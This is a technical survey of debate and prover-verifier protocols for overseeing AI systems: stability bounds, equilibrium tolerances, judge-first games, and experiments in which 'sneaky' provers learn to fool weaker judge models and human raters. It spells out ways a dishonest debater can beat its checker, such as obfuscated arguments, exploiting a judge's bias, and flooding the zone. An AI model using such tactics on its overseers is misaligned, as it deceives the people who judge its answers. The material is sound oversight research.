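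Nobody can carry out this construction, because each shift requires a comparison with the true answers. It therefore proves that a good policy for Bob exists, but not that training would find one. The bound on Bob's size also grows in proportion to 2²ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step, which is a factor of about 1,000 for five sub-claims and about a trillion for twenty. In the 2025 version, q therefore has to stay small, but the obvious way to make an argument stable is to add more evidence, which increases q.

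The completeness guarantee also leaves out many true answers, as Barnes pointed out in a comment on a summary of the paper by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In Barnes's view, the original difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same, and a protocol can always achieve soundness by rejecting both. Barnes said the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Those examples include long honest arguments in which every step has to be right, and such arguments aren't stable. Irving agreed that the paper doesn't settle whether obfuscation is a serious problem for recursive schemes.

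Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if each human judgment in an unstable argument has enough independent evidence behind it, the argument can be made stable by taking a majority vote over the evidence at every level. But safety, as well as usefulness, then depends on the evidence being independent. If twenty studies all use the same faulty data, a vote over them gives a stable argument for a false conclusion. The protocol can't check independence, so someone has to establish it by other means.

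A biased judge causes a different problem. Another commenter asked what would happen if the judge always underrated claims with a negative tone. Alice could choose sub-claims that trigger this bias. Bob would lose whether he disagreed with the judge or agreed and contradicted his earlier estimates. Irving replied that such errors can make the full argument unsafe before any debate begins, although some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of error.

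### An error in the first version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem when they revised the paper in July 2026. A small example shows one place where the 2025 proof of soundness fails.

In the 2025 protocol, Bob's probability for a sub-claim can depend on the answers the protocol has drawn for earlier ones. Suppose Alice defends a false claim F by arguing that A is true and that A implies F, and neither debater knows whether A is true. Bob gives F a probability of 0. To stay consistent, he gives A a probability of ½. If the protocol draws "true" for A, he gives "A implies F" a probability of 0. If the protocol draws "false" for A, he gives "A implies F" a probability of 1. In both cases F comes out false, as he predicted.

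But the draw is random and contains no information about A. Alice can exploit this by always picking "A implies F" for the next round. If Bob's probability for it is 0, she says it is too low, and there is a 50% chance that the sub-claim is true. If his probability is 1, she says it is too high, and there is a 50% chance that the sub-claim is false. She can't lose when his probability is compared with the truth, and her average gain is half the stake, even though she doesn't know where the flaw is.

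Bob could give both parts a probability of ½ regardless of the draw. F would then come out true a quarter of the time, which contradicts his estimate of 0, and Alice could exploit that instead. The 2025 proof doesn't account for this because it treats the drawn answers as the true ones.

The loophole closes if the next round uses Bob's overall probability for the chosen sub-claim, which is ½ here whatever the draw. He can then link his answers so that F always comes out false, without giving Alice anything to exploit. But an honest Alice now needs an argument that holds even when errors are linked. Suppose five studies support a claim, a majority decides it, and each study has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If Bob makes exactly three studies fail together whenever any fail, the majority can be wrong 8.3% of the time.

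The stability condition in the 2025 version required ρ to be below 1, meaning that errors shrink as they pass from sub-claims to the claim they support. This is possible when errors are nearly independent. But linked errors can all occur at once, so ρ is then at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its sub-claims. The corrected guarantee allows larger values, such as ρ = 4 for the two-thirds majority, and depends on ρ and the depth d, the number of times the debate breaks a claim down.

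### Why the estimator has to follow

In the completeness guarantee, a single honest policy for Alice works against every Bob, so she can safely commit to it before he chooses his policy. In the soundness guarantee, for every Alice there is a Bob who holds her payoff down, but that Bob may depend on which Alice he faces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore analyse Stackelberg equilibria with Alice as leader and Bob as follower.

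A variation on the recipe for obfuscated arguments shows what can go wrong if Bob commits first. Suppose Alice's policy contains a very large number N and its two secret prime factors. To defend a false claim F, she lets A be the statement that the middle digit of N's smaller factor is even. She knows whether A is true, so she knows whether the flaw is in A or in "A implies F". A Bob who can't factor N can do no better than assign each part a probability of ½. Alice can then predict the direction of his error correctly every time.

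If Alice commits first, Bob's policy can include the same factors, so he can give the right probabilities. Each Alice of this kind therefore loses to some Bob. But if factoring is hard, no single Bob with limited computing power beats all of them, because another Alice could always use a different N.

This example also limits what we can conclude about Nash equilibria. In a zero-sum game, Stackelberg and Nash payoffs are guaranteed to match only if the leader may randomise, but the theorem assumes that Alice fixes a single deterministic policy in advance. It therefore doesn't cover the case where Alice randomises by choosing a new pair of secret primes for every debate, so that Bob can't prepare for the particular primes. It does cover exact Nash equilibria in which each debater uses a single deterministic policy, because in a zero-sum game any such equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium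 with Alice as leader.

A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary raised the same issue, asking what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the context she works from. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

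### Every equilibrium, within a tolerance

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium of its game leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. The debate that rewarded agreement fails this standard because it has a lying equilibrium as well as an honest one. Their theorem shows that prover-estimator debate meets the standard for Stackelberg equilibria with Alice as leader, including approximate ones, provided that the questions have stable arguments that Alice can find.

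The two guarantees lead to this result in a few steps. Consider an approximate equilibrium in which Alice can gain at most α by committing to a different policy, and Bob can gain at most α by responding differently. Let γ be the share of questions that Alice answers wrongly. By soundness, Bob could hold her payoff to (1 − γ)w + η. He is within α of his best response, so she gets at most (1 − γ)w + η + α. By completeness, she could get at least (1 − ε)w by committing to honesty. She is within α of her best commitment, so

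(1 − ε)w − α ≤ (1 − γ)w + η + α

γ ≤ ε + (η + 2α)/w

This leaves out the rare questions that have no stable argument, which add a little to the error.

The bound depends on the ratio of α to w. If α is half of w, the bound allows Alice to be wrong about everything. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the stakes grow with every round, so w, the lowest stake, has to be small. A deeper debate needs a smaller w, so training must come closer to an exact equilibrium.

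In the corrected theorem, Alice's answers are correct with probability at least 1 − 5ε if the debaters are within

α = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹

of equilibrium. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.01/256, or about 0.00004. So if arguments are as robust as a two-thirds majority and the debate goes three levels deep, training has to come within 0.00004 of equilibrium to guarantee 95% accuracy. The table shows how quickly the tolerance shrinks for less robust arguments and deeper debates, with ε still at 0.01.

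| | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All studies agree (ρ = 2)** | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.00016 |
| **Two thirds agree (ρ = 4)** | 0.0006 | 0.00004 | 0.000002 |
| **50 of 99 agree (ρ = 50)** | 0.000004 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000000000006 |

The 2025 theorem guaranteed 96% accuracy for the same ε, but its tolerance was far smaller. Its stakes grew 800-fold in every round, so at depth 3 the initial reward was about 2 × 10⁻¹² and the tolerance about 10⁻¹⁴. It also required that Alice lack the stable arguments she needs on at most about one question in 160 trillion. No realistic training process could meet these conditions, or even let anyone test whether they had been met.

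A tolerance of 0.00004 is measurable but demanding. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring an average payoff to this precision would take about 6.5 million debates. If the tolerance isn't met, the theorem no longer rules out that Alice will lie, though she won't necessarily do so. Whether training gets this close to an equilibrium, or approaches one at all, is a separate question.

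Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average payoff, because it falls below a known threshold if she can't find stable arguments for true answers. This check works only if Bob is close to his best response, since a high payoff could also mean that Alice has learned to exploit Bob's poor estimates. Developers would have to keep training new Bobs against a fixed Alice to see whether any could lower her payoff, and a failed search wouldn't prove that no such Bob exists.

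## A debate protocol in which honesty wins against every opponent

In prover-estimator debate, the policy Bob needs to beat a dishonest Alice depends on her policy, so the guarantee holds only if she commits to it first. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that gives Bob a single policy to use against every Alice. It handles the same class of questions, those with stable arguments. Its guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas the earlier one held on average over many questions.

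### The protocol

Alice first answers a yes-or-no question. The rules fix in advance a number of levels d, a limit ρ on sensitivity, and a rule that derives the answer to a claim from the answers to its sub-claims. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and says of each whether it is true or false. If the rule, applied to her answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
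2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 1.
4. After d levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

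Bob doesn't need to know whether any sub-claim is true. He only needs to understand how the sub-claims combine.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If 16 of those 66 answers were wrong, 50 supporting studies would remain, still a majority, so it takes 17 errors to overturn the result. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them at once changes the result. Here, the sub-claims about any 17 of the 66 supporting studies form a sensitive block.

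Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that fit side by side without overlapping. Here it is 3, because three blocks use up 51 studies and only 15 are left. The fractional version lets blocks overlap by giving each block B a weight w_B:

maximise the sum of all w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, (sum of w_B over the blocks that contain i) ≤ 1

*Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) notes that this linear program gives ordinary block sensitivity if the weights must be whole numbers. In the example, the best solution spreads the weight evenly over all blocks of 17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use the round figure of 4, which is also the stability parameter of a two-thirds majority.

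For a logical AND, where the conclusion needs all q steps of an argument, each step is its own block, and the sensitivity again equals the stability parameter, q. But sensitivity also depends on Alice's answers. If she denies the conclusion because one particular step fails, only reversing that answer would change the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 1.

A second linear program gives Bob his probabilities. It puts a weight tᵢ on each sub-claim:

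minimise the sum of all tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, (sum of tᵢ over the sub-claims in B) ≥ 1

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. The two programs are duals, so their best totals are equal. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, each supporting study has weight 1/17, and Bob picks it with probability 1/66.

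We can also read the two programs as a game of hide-and-seek. A liar chooses a sensitive block in which to hide errors, and Bob wins if the sub-claim he picks is in that block. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) explain in *Multiagent Systems* that the players' equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game solve a pair of dual linear programs. Here the liar does best to choose each block with probability proportional to its weight, and Bob does best to pick each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. Bob then wins with probability 1 divided by the sensitivity.

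The best search often checks some sub-claims with higher probability than others. Suppose the claim also requires that a database behind all the studies is genuine. This raises the sensitivity by 1, to 83/17 or about 4.9. Bob picks the database with probability 17/83, about 20%, and each supporting study with probability 1/83. If he picked uniformly among the 67 sub-claims that Alice calls true, he would catch a false database only 1.5% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies robust computations, whose results stay the same when any small fraction of the answers is wrong. Uniform sampling is enough for these. The database example isn't robust in this sense, because a wrong answer about the database alone changes the result.

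An arbitrary rule with 99 sub-claims could have an astronomical number of sensitive blocks to consider, so Li and colleagues assume a simple rule, such as majority or AND.

### How often Bob catches a lie

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she answers wrongly at the current level.

1. B isn't empty, because correct answers to all the sub-claims would give the correct result, and hers is wrong.
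2. Reversing her answers in B makes them all correct, which changes the result. B is therefore a sensitive block.
3. Bob's weights in B add up to at least 1, and all his weights together add up to at most ρ. He therefore picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, one level down.

If Alice lies, then after d levels there is a chance of at least 1/ρᵈ that she has already lost or is still defending a wrong answer, which the person's judgment then exposes. This holds for any lie and any way of breaking it into sub-claims, even if neither debater knows where the errors are. If Alice is honest, she is certain to win as long as she can find sub-claims with a sensitivity of at most ρ at every level and answer them correctly.

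With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is 1 in 64, so Li and colleagues repeat the debate. If Alice has to win every run, a liar survives N runs with probability at most (63/64)ᴺ, which falls below 1% at N = 293. Each run uses one human judgment, so this requires 293 judgments, compared with 970,299 to check every end point of a tree with 99 sub-claims per level. The table shows how many judgments it takes to catch a liar with 99% probability.

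| | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All studies agree (ρ = 2)** | 7 | 35 | 146 |
| **Two thirds agree (ρ = 4)** | 17 | 293 | 4,714 |
| **50 of 99 agree (ρ = 50)** | 228 | 576,000 | 1.4 billion |
| **Judging every end point** | 99 | 970,299 | 9.5 billion |

Sampling saves few judgments when the argument is fragile. At depth 1, it takes more judgments than checking all 99 studies, because random picks often repeat the same study.

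These numbers hold only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person errs at random in 1% of judgments, an honest Alice wins all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. The rules could allow a few losses, but it would then take more runs to tell an honest Alice from a liar. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that wrong verdicts can also lead to more mistakes in training. In some learning problems, the best debaters make only M mistakes with a reliable judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to M × k.

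### Testing the word "dominant"

Li and colleagues write that following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for each debater. Shoham and Leyton-Brown distinguish several strengths of dominance. A strictly dominant policy does better than every alternative against every opponent. A weakly dominant policy never does worse than any alternative, and does better than each one against at least one opponent. A very weakly dominant policy never does worse than any alternative but doesn't have to do better, which is the definition used so far.

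On any question with a suitable decomposition, honesty weakly dominates every lie for Alice. If she is honest, she is certain to win against every Bob, so no other policy can do better, and every lie does worse against a Bob who samples. The dominance isn't strict, because a careless Bob may fail to catch a lie, which then does as well as honesty.

Sampling is not a dominant policy for Bob. Suppose there is one level and Alice has lied about 17 of the 66 supporting studies. Sampling picks one of the 17 about 26% of the time, but a Bob who knows which studies she lied about wins every time. With three levels, Bob's chance of winning by sampling can be as low as 1 in 64, while a Bob who knows where the lies are still wins every time. A Bob who could locate every lie would have a dominant policy, but obfuscated arguments are a problem because he can't locate them all. Sampling guarantees him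 a minimum chance of winning against any lie, which is closer to what Shoham and Leyton-Brown call a maxmin or "safety level" strategy.

Repetition nearly eliminates the advantage of knowing where the lie is. If 293 runs catch every liar at least 99% of the time, that knowledge can raise the chance of catching one by at most one percentage point. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021) calls a strategy "ε-approximately dominant" if it is never more than ε worse than any alternative, and here ε would be 0.01.

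Sampling is nearly dominant only against an Alice who is either fully honest or wrong about the main question. If there is again one level, and Alice answers the main question correctly but is wrong about a single supporting study, a Bob who knows which study it is can win by picking it, while sampling finds it only about 23% of the time in 17 runs. Missing this error does not harm the user, because Alice's main answer is still correct.

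### Every exact equilibrium is truthful

The protocol can work even if Bob has no dominant policy. Suppose the main question has a suitable decomposition that Alice can find, and each debater's payoff is their probability of winning. Suppose also that the debaters are in a Nash equilibrium in which Alice answers the main question wrongly with probability γ.

1. By switching to honesty, Alice would win for certain. She must therefore already win for certain, since otherwise she could gain by switching.
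2. Bob's payoff is therefore 0.
3. By switching to sampling, Bob would win with probability at least γ/ρᵈ. Since he can't gain by switching, γ must be 0.

So Alice answers truthfully in every exact Nash equilibrium. Subgame-perfect and trembling-hand perfect equilibria are also Nash equilibria, so she is truthful in those too. She is also truthful in Stackelberg equilibria where she is the leader, because if her policy sometimes lies, she is no longer certain to win against Bob's best response.

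With Bob as leader, the result can fail. An Alice who responds optimally always wins, so Bob gets 0 whatever he commits to, and always picking the first sub-claim on the list is as good for him as any other policy. If he commits to that, Alice can tell the truth about the first sub-claim, lie about others and still be certain to win. Telling the truth about all of them gives her the same payoff, so whether she lies depends on how she breaks the tie.

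Designers can avoid this by writing the sampling into the rules, since sampling requires no knowledge of the answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses the general form of this step, in which the verifier runs the honest opponent itself and so turns a debate into a protocol with one prover. In the influence diagram, Bob's decisions become chance nodes and Alice is the only agent left. All her optimal policies are truthful, so there is no equilibrium to select. However, the protocol loses any ability a trained Bob might have to find lies faster.

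None of this covers questions without a suitable decomposition. Suppose that 50 of the 99 studies support a claim, and the limit ρ is 4. If Alice truthfully says so, the sensitivity is 50 and she loses. If she says that only 33 studies support it, she has lied about 17, but the sensitivity of her answers is about 3.9 and she passes the check. With one level and one run, she wins about 74% of the time. Repetition protects the user, because Alice would win all of 17 runs with this lie less than 1% of the time. But she still never wins this question by answering honestly, so she has no reason to prefer honesty unless the rules let her decline to answer.

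### How much tolerance leaves room for lies

Trained debaters will reach an equilibrium only approximately. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 again, if Bob can't tell where Alice's errors are, his best chance of winning against a lie is 1 in 64. If Alice always lies and Bob samples, she wins 63 of every 64 debates, so honesty would raise her chance of winning by only 1/64, or about 1.6 percentage points. If the tolerance is at least that large, lying on every question is an approximate equilibrium, even though every exact equilibrium is truthful. This is an example of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's warning that an approximate equilibrium need not be close to any exact one.

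The argument for exact equilibria also gives a general bound. If neither debater can gain more than ε by switching, Alice wins with probability at least 1 − ε, so Bob wins with probability at most ε. Sampling would give him at least γ/ρᵈ, which can exceed his current payoff by at most ε. Therefore

γ ≤ 2ερᵈ

The factor of 2 is needed because Bob may also play suboptimally. If he samples only half the time and otherwise loses, Alice can always lie and the two are still in an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of just 1/128. To keep wrong answers below 5% in a single run, the debaters have to be within about 0.0004 of equilibrium.

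With 293 runs, the bound becomes γ ≤ 2ε/0.99, and a tolerance of about 0.025 is enough for the same accuracy. The corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate required a tolerance of about 0.00004 at the same sensitivity and depth. This improvement requires 293 human judgments per question, and it depends on Alice losing the whole reward if she loses even one run. If her reward were her average result over the runs, a liar could still earn 63/64 of the full reward.

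### The cost of asking people

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, show it the whole tree of sub-claims, and let it exchange any messages it likes with Alice. They assume that every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that no two end points ask the same question. To be right with probability at least 1 − e, the checker then needs at least

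(1 − 2e)ρᵈ

human judgments. For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 63, so the protocol's 293 is within a factor of five of the minimum.

The proof shows that however the checker spreads its questions, some sensitive block of end points receives on average at most a 1/ρᵈ share of them. If the person's judgments differed only in that block, the correct answer to the main question would change, but a checker that asks few questions would probably not detect the difference.

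The bound assumes that the checker can learn about human judgment only by asking for answers, and it includes any questions Bob asks. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one judgment from the judge, but its debaters have to work through the whole tree.

A protocol could do better if the answers had a known mathematical structure. Chen, Kalai and Xi show that one query is enough when a low-degree polynomial generates the answers and the prover has limited computing power. Li and colleagues doubt that methods that in effect read the code behind the answers could work for human judgment.

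Chiesa and colleagues propose that the person attach a digital signature to each answer. Alice could then prove what the person said without anyone asking again, and the protocol would need neither an opponent nor a robust argument. But it would need a trustworthy signer, and the person would still have to answer every question that comes up in Alice's computation. Signatures make checking easy, but they save human effort only if people have already given the answers or the answers come from another source, such as a database.

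## A judge who is also a player

The protocols so far treat the judge as a chance node with a given rule. A designer can instead reward the judge for accuracy, which makes the judge a player. In the influence diagram, the judge's utility depends on the judgment J and on a new chance node for the correct answer. Someone therefore has to know the correct answers during training, a requirement debate was meant to avoid. The designer hopes the judge will learn a way of checking arguments that also works on questions whose answers nobody knows.

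A judge who wants accuracy and a debater who wants to win share some interests, so their game isn't zero-sum. Different solution concepts can then give different results, and the outcome depends heavily on who commits first.

### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple game of this kind in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). The only debater, a powerful but untrusted prover, sends a single message about a yes-or-no question. The judge, a weaker but trusted verifier, reads the message and reports a probability for each answer.

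For example, the question might be whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to exactly 1,000. The judge can't search through all the combinations, but if the prover sends a combination, the judge can add it up.

Let x be the question, y the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and z the message. Let p(y | x, z) be the probability that the judge gives to answer y. Each player tries to minimise a loss:

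judge's loss = average of −log p(y | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log p(1 | x, z)

The prover always argues for yes, even when the correct answer is no. When the correct answer is yes, both players have the same loss and want the judge to be convinced, but when it is no, their interests are opposed.

A good outcome is a sound and complete protocol, in which some prover can convince the judge that the answer is yes exactly when it is yes. Anil and colleagues assume that the judge has a policy available that achieves this, and ask which versions of the game lead the players to it.

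### Eight orders of play

The players can commit to their policies at the same time, or either can go first. The question can become known before, between or after their commitments. This gives eight versions of the game, although in all of them the prover speaks before the judge answers. The table shows the results Anil and colleagues report. Its last column is about a toy game described below.

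| Order | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | Failure | Does gradient descent find a good protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge, prover, question** | Yes | Yes | None | Yes, if it starts nearby |
| **Judge, question, prover** | Yes | Yes | None | Yes, if it starts nearby |
| **Both together, question** | Yes | No | Ignored prover | Yes |
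| **Prover, judge, question** | No | No | Prover conveys nothing | No |
| **Prover, question, judge** | No | No | Trivial judge | No |
| **Question, both together** | No | No | Trivial judge | No |
| **Question, judge, prover** | No | No | Trivial judge | No |
| **Question, prover, judge** | No | No | Trivial judge | No |

**The trivial judge.** In the last four rows, the judge knows the question before choosing a policy. If the answer is yes, the policy "always say yes" has zero loss, and likewise for no. Such a policy involves no checking and is useless for any other question. A network that memorises the answers to its training questions fails in the same way.

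The first "no" in these four rows looks too strict. A sound and complete protocol makes no error on the known question, so the judge can't improve on it, and the prover can't change a correct verdict. The protocol is therefore an equilibrium by the usual definitions, but it is one of many, and nothing favours it over the trivial ones.

**The prover who conveys nothing.** In the fourth row, the prover commits first and the judge responds. Suppose that half of all questions have the answer yes and the judge can't tell which without help. The judge's best response to each message is to report q, the actual probability of yes given that message. Whatever the prover's policy, q averages ½. Since −log q is a convex function,

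average of −log q ≥ −log ½

and the two sides are equal only if q is always ½. The prover therefore does best to send messages that are unrelated to the answer. With logarithms to base 2, its loss is then 1. If its messages moved q to 0.9 half the time and to 0.1 the other half, its loss would be about 1.74, because being doubted costs it more than being believed gains it.

Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true. The failure depends on the shape of the loss. A prover rewarded only for a high average of q would score the same under every policy, since that average is fixed.

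### Why the judge should commit first

If the judge commits first and the question comes later, the equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols. The argument runs as follows:

1. Under a sound and complete protocol, the judge's loss is zero. It can't be lower, so the judge has no reason to change.
2. Suppose the judge would sometimes accept a certain message on a question whose answer is no. A prover who responds optimally will send such a message, and the judge's loss is above zero.
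3. Suppose no message fully convinces the judge on some question whose answer is yes. The judge's loss is again above zero.
4. The judge could have had zero loss by committing to the sound and complete policy, so neither case is an equilibrium.

This argument has a small gap because of the logarithm. A sound judge gives yes a probability of 0 whenever the answer is no, and −log 0 is infinite. The prover's average loss is then infinite whatever it does, so a prover that minimizes only its average loss has no reason to send proofs when the answer is yes. The argument requires either a prover that does its best on each question separately or a judge that never reports exactly 0. In their analysis of the toy game, Anil and colleagues add a term to the judge's loss that keeps the judge from reporting exactly 0.

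Prover-estimator debate needed the opposite order, but here one fixed method of checking works against every prover.

### The ignored prover

When both players commit at the same time, every sound and complete protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but other equilibria exist. In one, the prover always sends the same empty message, and the judge ignores all messages and reports ½. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the judge would ignore any proofs the prover sent, and the prover sends no proofs for the judge to check. Anil and colleagues therefore call this a coordination problem.

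Trembling-hand perfection removes this equilibrium if the judge can check proofs. If the prover sometimes sends a correct combination of numbers by accident, the judge gains by accepting it, and the prover then gains by sending more of them. The equilibrium survives if the prover can only make assertions that the judge can't check. A prover may say "the answer is yes" by accident equally often whether or not it is true, so the judge has no reason to listen.

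A similar effect may help in training. In the toy game, the question is a single bit. The prover can send one token only when the bit is 1, another only when it is 0, and the remaining tokens in either case. Anil and colleagues proved that if every permitted token starts with a positive probability and the judge learns much faster than the prover, simultaneous gradient descent reaches the good protocol. If the prover's updates instead take the judge's response into account, as in the prover-first game, the prover ends up sending only meaningless tokens.

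### Experiments from 2021

Stackelberg equilibria take a lot of computation to find, so Anil and colleagues trained for Nash equilibria and then tested whether the result was also a judge-first equilibrium. They froze the judge and attacked it by training the prover further and by optimising individual messages directly. For comparison, they trained a second judge with a prover that always argued for the correct answer.

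In the toy game, with 16 tokens, both judges accepted every case where the answer was yes. The judge from the adversarial game also rejected every case where the answer was no, while the judge with the cooperative partner rejected none of them.

In a second task, the judge had to decide whether a small plus sign hidden in a 10 × 10 image was blue, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send coordinates. When there was no blue plus, it sent the location of whichever patch looked most like one. The judge from the adversarial game rejected all false claims by the retrained prover and 99% of those made with optimised messages. The other judge again rejected none. The good result came from the best of four training runs, at its best point. (The paper's tables label these figures "precision", but a precision of zero is impossible for a judge that accepts every true case.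 The captions call it specificity, which fits.)

These were tiny tasks, but the comparison shows that a judge can look perfect during training without having learned to check anything.

### A floor under the judge

Even the equilibrium in which the judge ignores the prover does the judge no harm. Let A be the highest expected payoff the judge can get without reading any messages. In a Nash equilibrium (π_J, π_P) between judge and prover,

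u_J(π_J, π_P) ≥ u_J(ignore all messages, π_P) = A

The inequality holds because π_J is a best response to π_P. The equality holds because messages change neither the correct answer nor the verdict of a judge who ignores them. So the judge does at least as well in any Nash equilibrium as when judging alone.

The proof works for any number of provers with any preferences. It also works for Stackelberg equilibria, since the judge can ignore messages whether it commits first or second. If the judge can gain at most ε by changing policy, its payoff is at least A − ε. Unlike the buyer in the used-car sale, a prover can affect the other player's payoff only through messages.

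The floor applies to the average over all questions, and the judge may do worse on some of them. Suppose that the answer to 20 of 100 questions is yes, and the judge has to answer either yes or no. Alone, the judge always says no and is right 80 times. Now suppose a prover commits first to claiming "yes" for all 20 questions where that is true and for 20 of the 80 where it is false. Half of these claims are true, so a judge who breaks ties in the prover's favour accepts them. The judge is still right 80 times, on the 20 true claims and the 60 remaining questions. But the prover has raised the number of yes verdicts from 0 to 40, and the judge is now wrong about 20 questions it would have got right by ignoring the prover.

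The proof also needs a judge who can ignore messages and does so whenever that is better. People may be unable to disregard a vivid argument once they have read it, or may not realise that they should. Suppose the prover claims "yes" for all 100 questions and the judge believes half the claims at random. On average, the judge then gets 10 of the 20 true claims and 40 of the 80 false ones right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, although the judge wants to be right. In the diagram, this is a fixed judge with an accuracy score attached, because the judge doesn't choose the best available policy.

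*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory of interactive proofs models the judge as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Earlier guarantees by the same authors for conversations between people and language models assumed an idealised judge and independent rounds. For real judges, developers have to measure the floor on accuracy. They can compare a judge's accuracy with and without the prover on questions with known answers, but a prover that finds new tricks later could still push accuracy below that floor.

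### Judging by the worst case

Anil and colleagues allow only provers that never randomise and judges that mix deterministic policies. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove that the judge-first theorem does not hold in general without these restrictions, because a judge-first equilibrium need not be a valid proof system and a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium. They call a system valid if its worst error rate on questions whose answer is yes, plus its worst error rate on questions whose answer is no, is less than 1.

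An average loss can cause this mismatch when no perfect judge is available. Suppose two policies are open to the judge, and both accept every true claim:

- Policy 1 accepts any false claim with probability 10%.
- Policy 2 always accepts false claims on 1% of the questions whose answer is no, and never on the others.

Policy 2 makes a tenth as many mistakes on average as policy 1, so a judge who minimises average error chooses it. But policy 2 lets a prover fool the judge every time on some questions. Only policy 1 is valid, because it gives the judge some protection on every question.

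The solution that Hammond and Adam-Day propose is to use worst-case losses. Let W₁ be the judge's highest error rate on any question with the answer yes, and W₀ the highest on any with the answer no. Then

judge's loss = W₁ + W₀

prover's loss = W₁ − W₀

If the problem has a valid proof system, then with these losses the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the judge moves first. In the example, policy 1 has a loss of 0.1 and policy 2 a loss of 1. Worst cases are hard to find, so Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the questions on which the judge does worst.

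Their protocol also lets the judge ask questions, which in principle extends the range of problems from NP to PSPACE, the same range as debate. In one experiment, the judge had to decide whether two small networks had the same structure. A judge that can ask questions can test this by picking a point in one network and asking the prover for the matching point in the other. Judges that could question a single prover learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. Judges in the other protocols didn't improve, because a judge limited to one message from the prover can't run this test, and the test is harder to learn with two provers.

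In a larger experiment, GPT-4o models acted as provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini acted as a judge that had to tell correct Python programs from versions with a subtle bug, which typically differed by about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, accuracy was about 11% higher with the questioning protocols than for a judge trained alone. A change to the training method then greatly raised the lone judge's accuracy, so part of that advantage probably came from a weak baseline. Under every protocol, the same change reduced the share of programs that the judge always got wrong, and debate did particularly well on this measure. Neither experiment used the paper's methods for worst-case losses and Stackelberg equilibria, so they don't test the theorem directly.

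### Solutions that a weaker judge can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. Their prover writes a full solution to a grade-school maths problem, and a much smaller model judges whether the answer is right. The researchers instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The prover earns reward for convincing solutions, which must be correct if it is helpful and wrong if it is sneaky.

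They prove a judge-first theorem for this game too, and their training loosely follows the same order. In each round, they train a new judge on solutions from all the earlier provers, then freeze it and train a new prover against it. The judge therefore learns from past attacks but doesn't anticipate the next one, which a true Stackelberg leader would do.

Over the rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the judge. When the judge had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, none of the three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. With a thousandth, some attacks kept succeeding for several rounds. A judge as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could simulate its mistakes.

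Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer became hard for people to assess. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge over the rounds, and sneaky ones became harder. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws. It suggests that arguments optimised to fool a model can also fool people, but it doesn't show that people fell below their floor.

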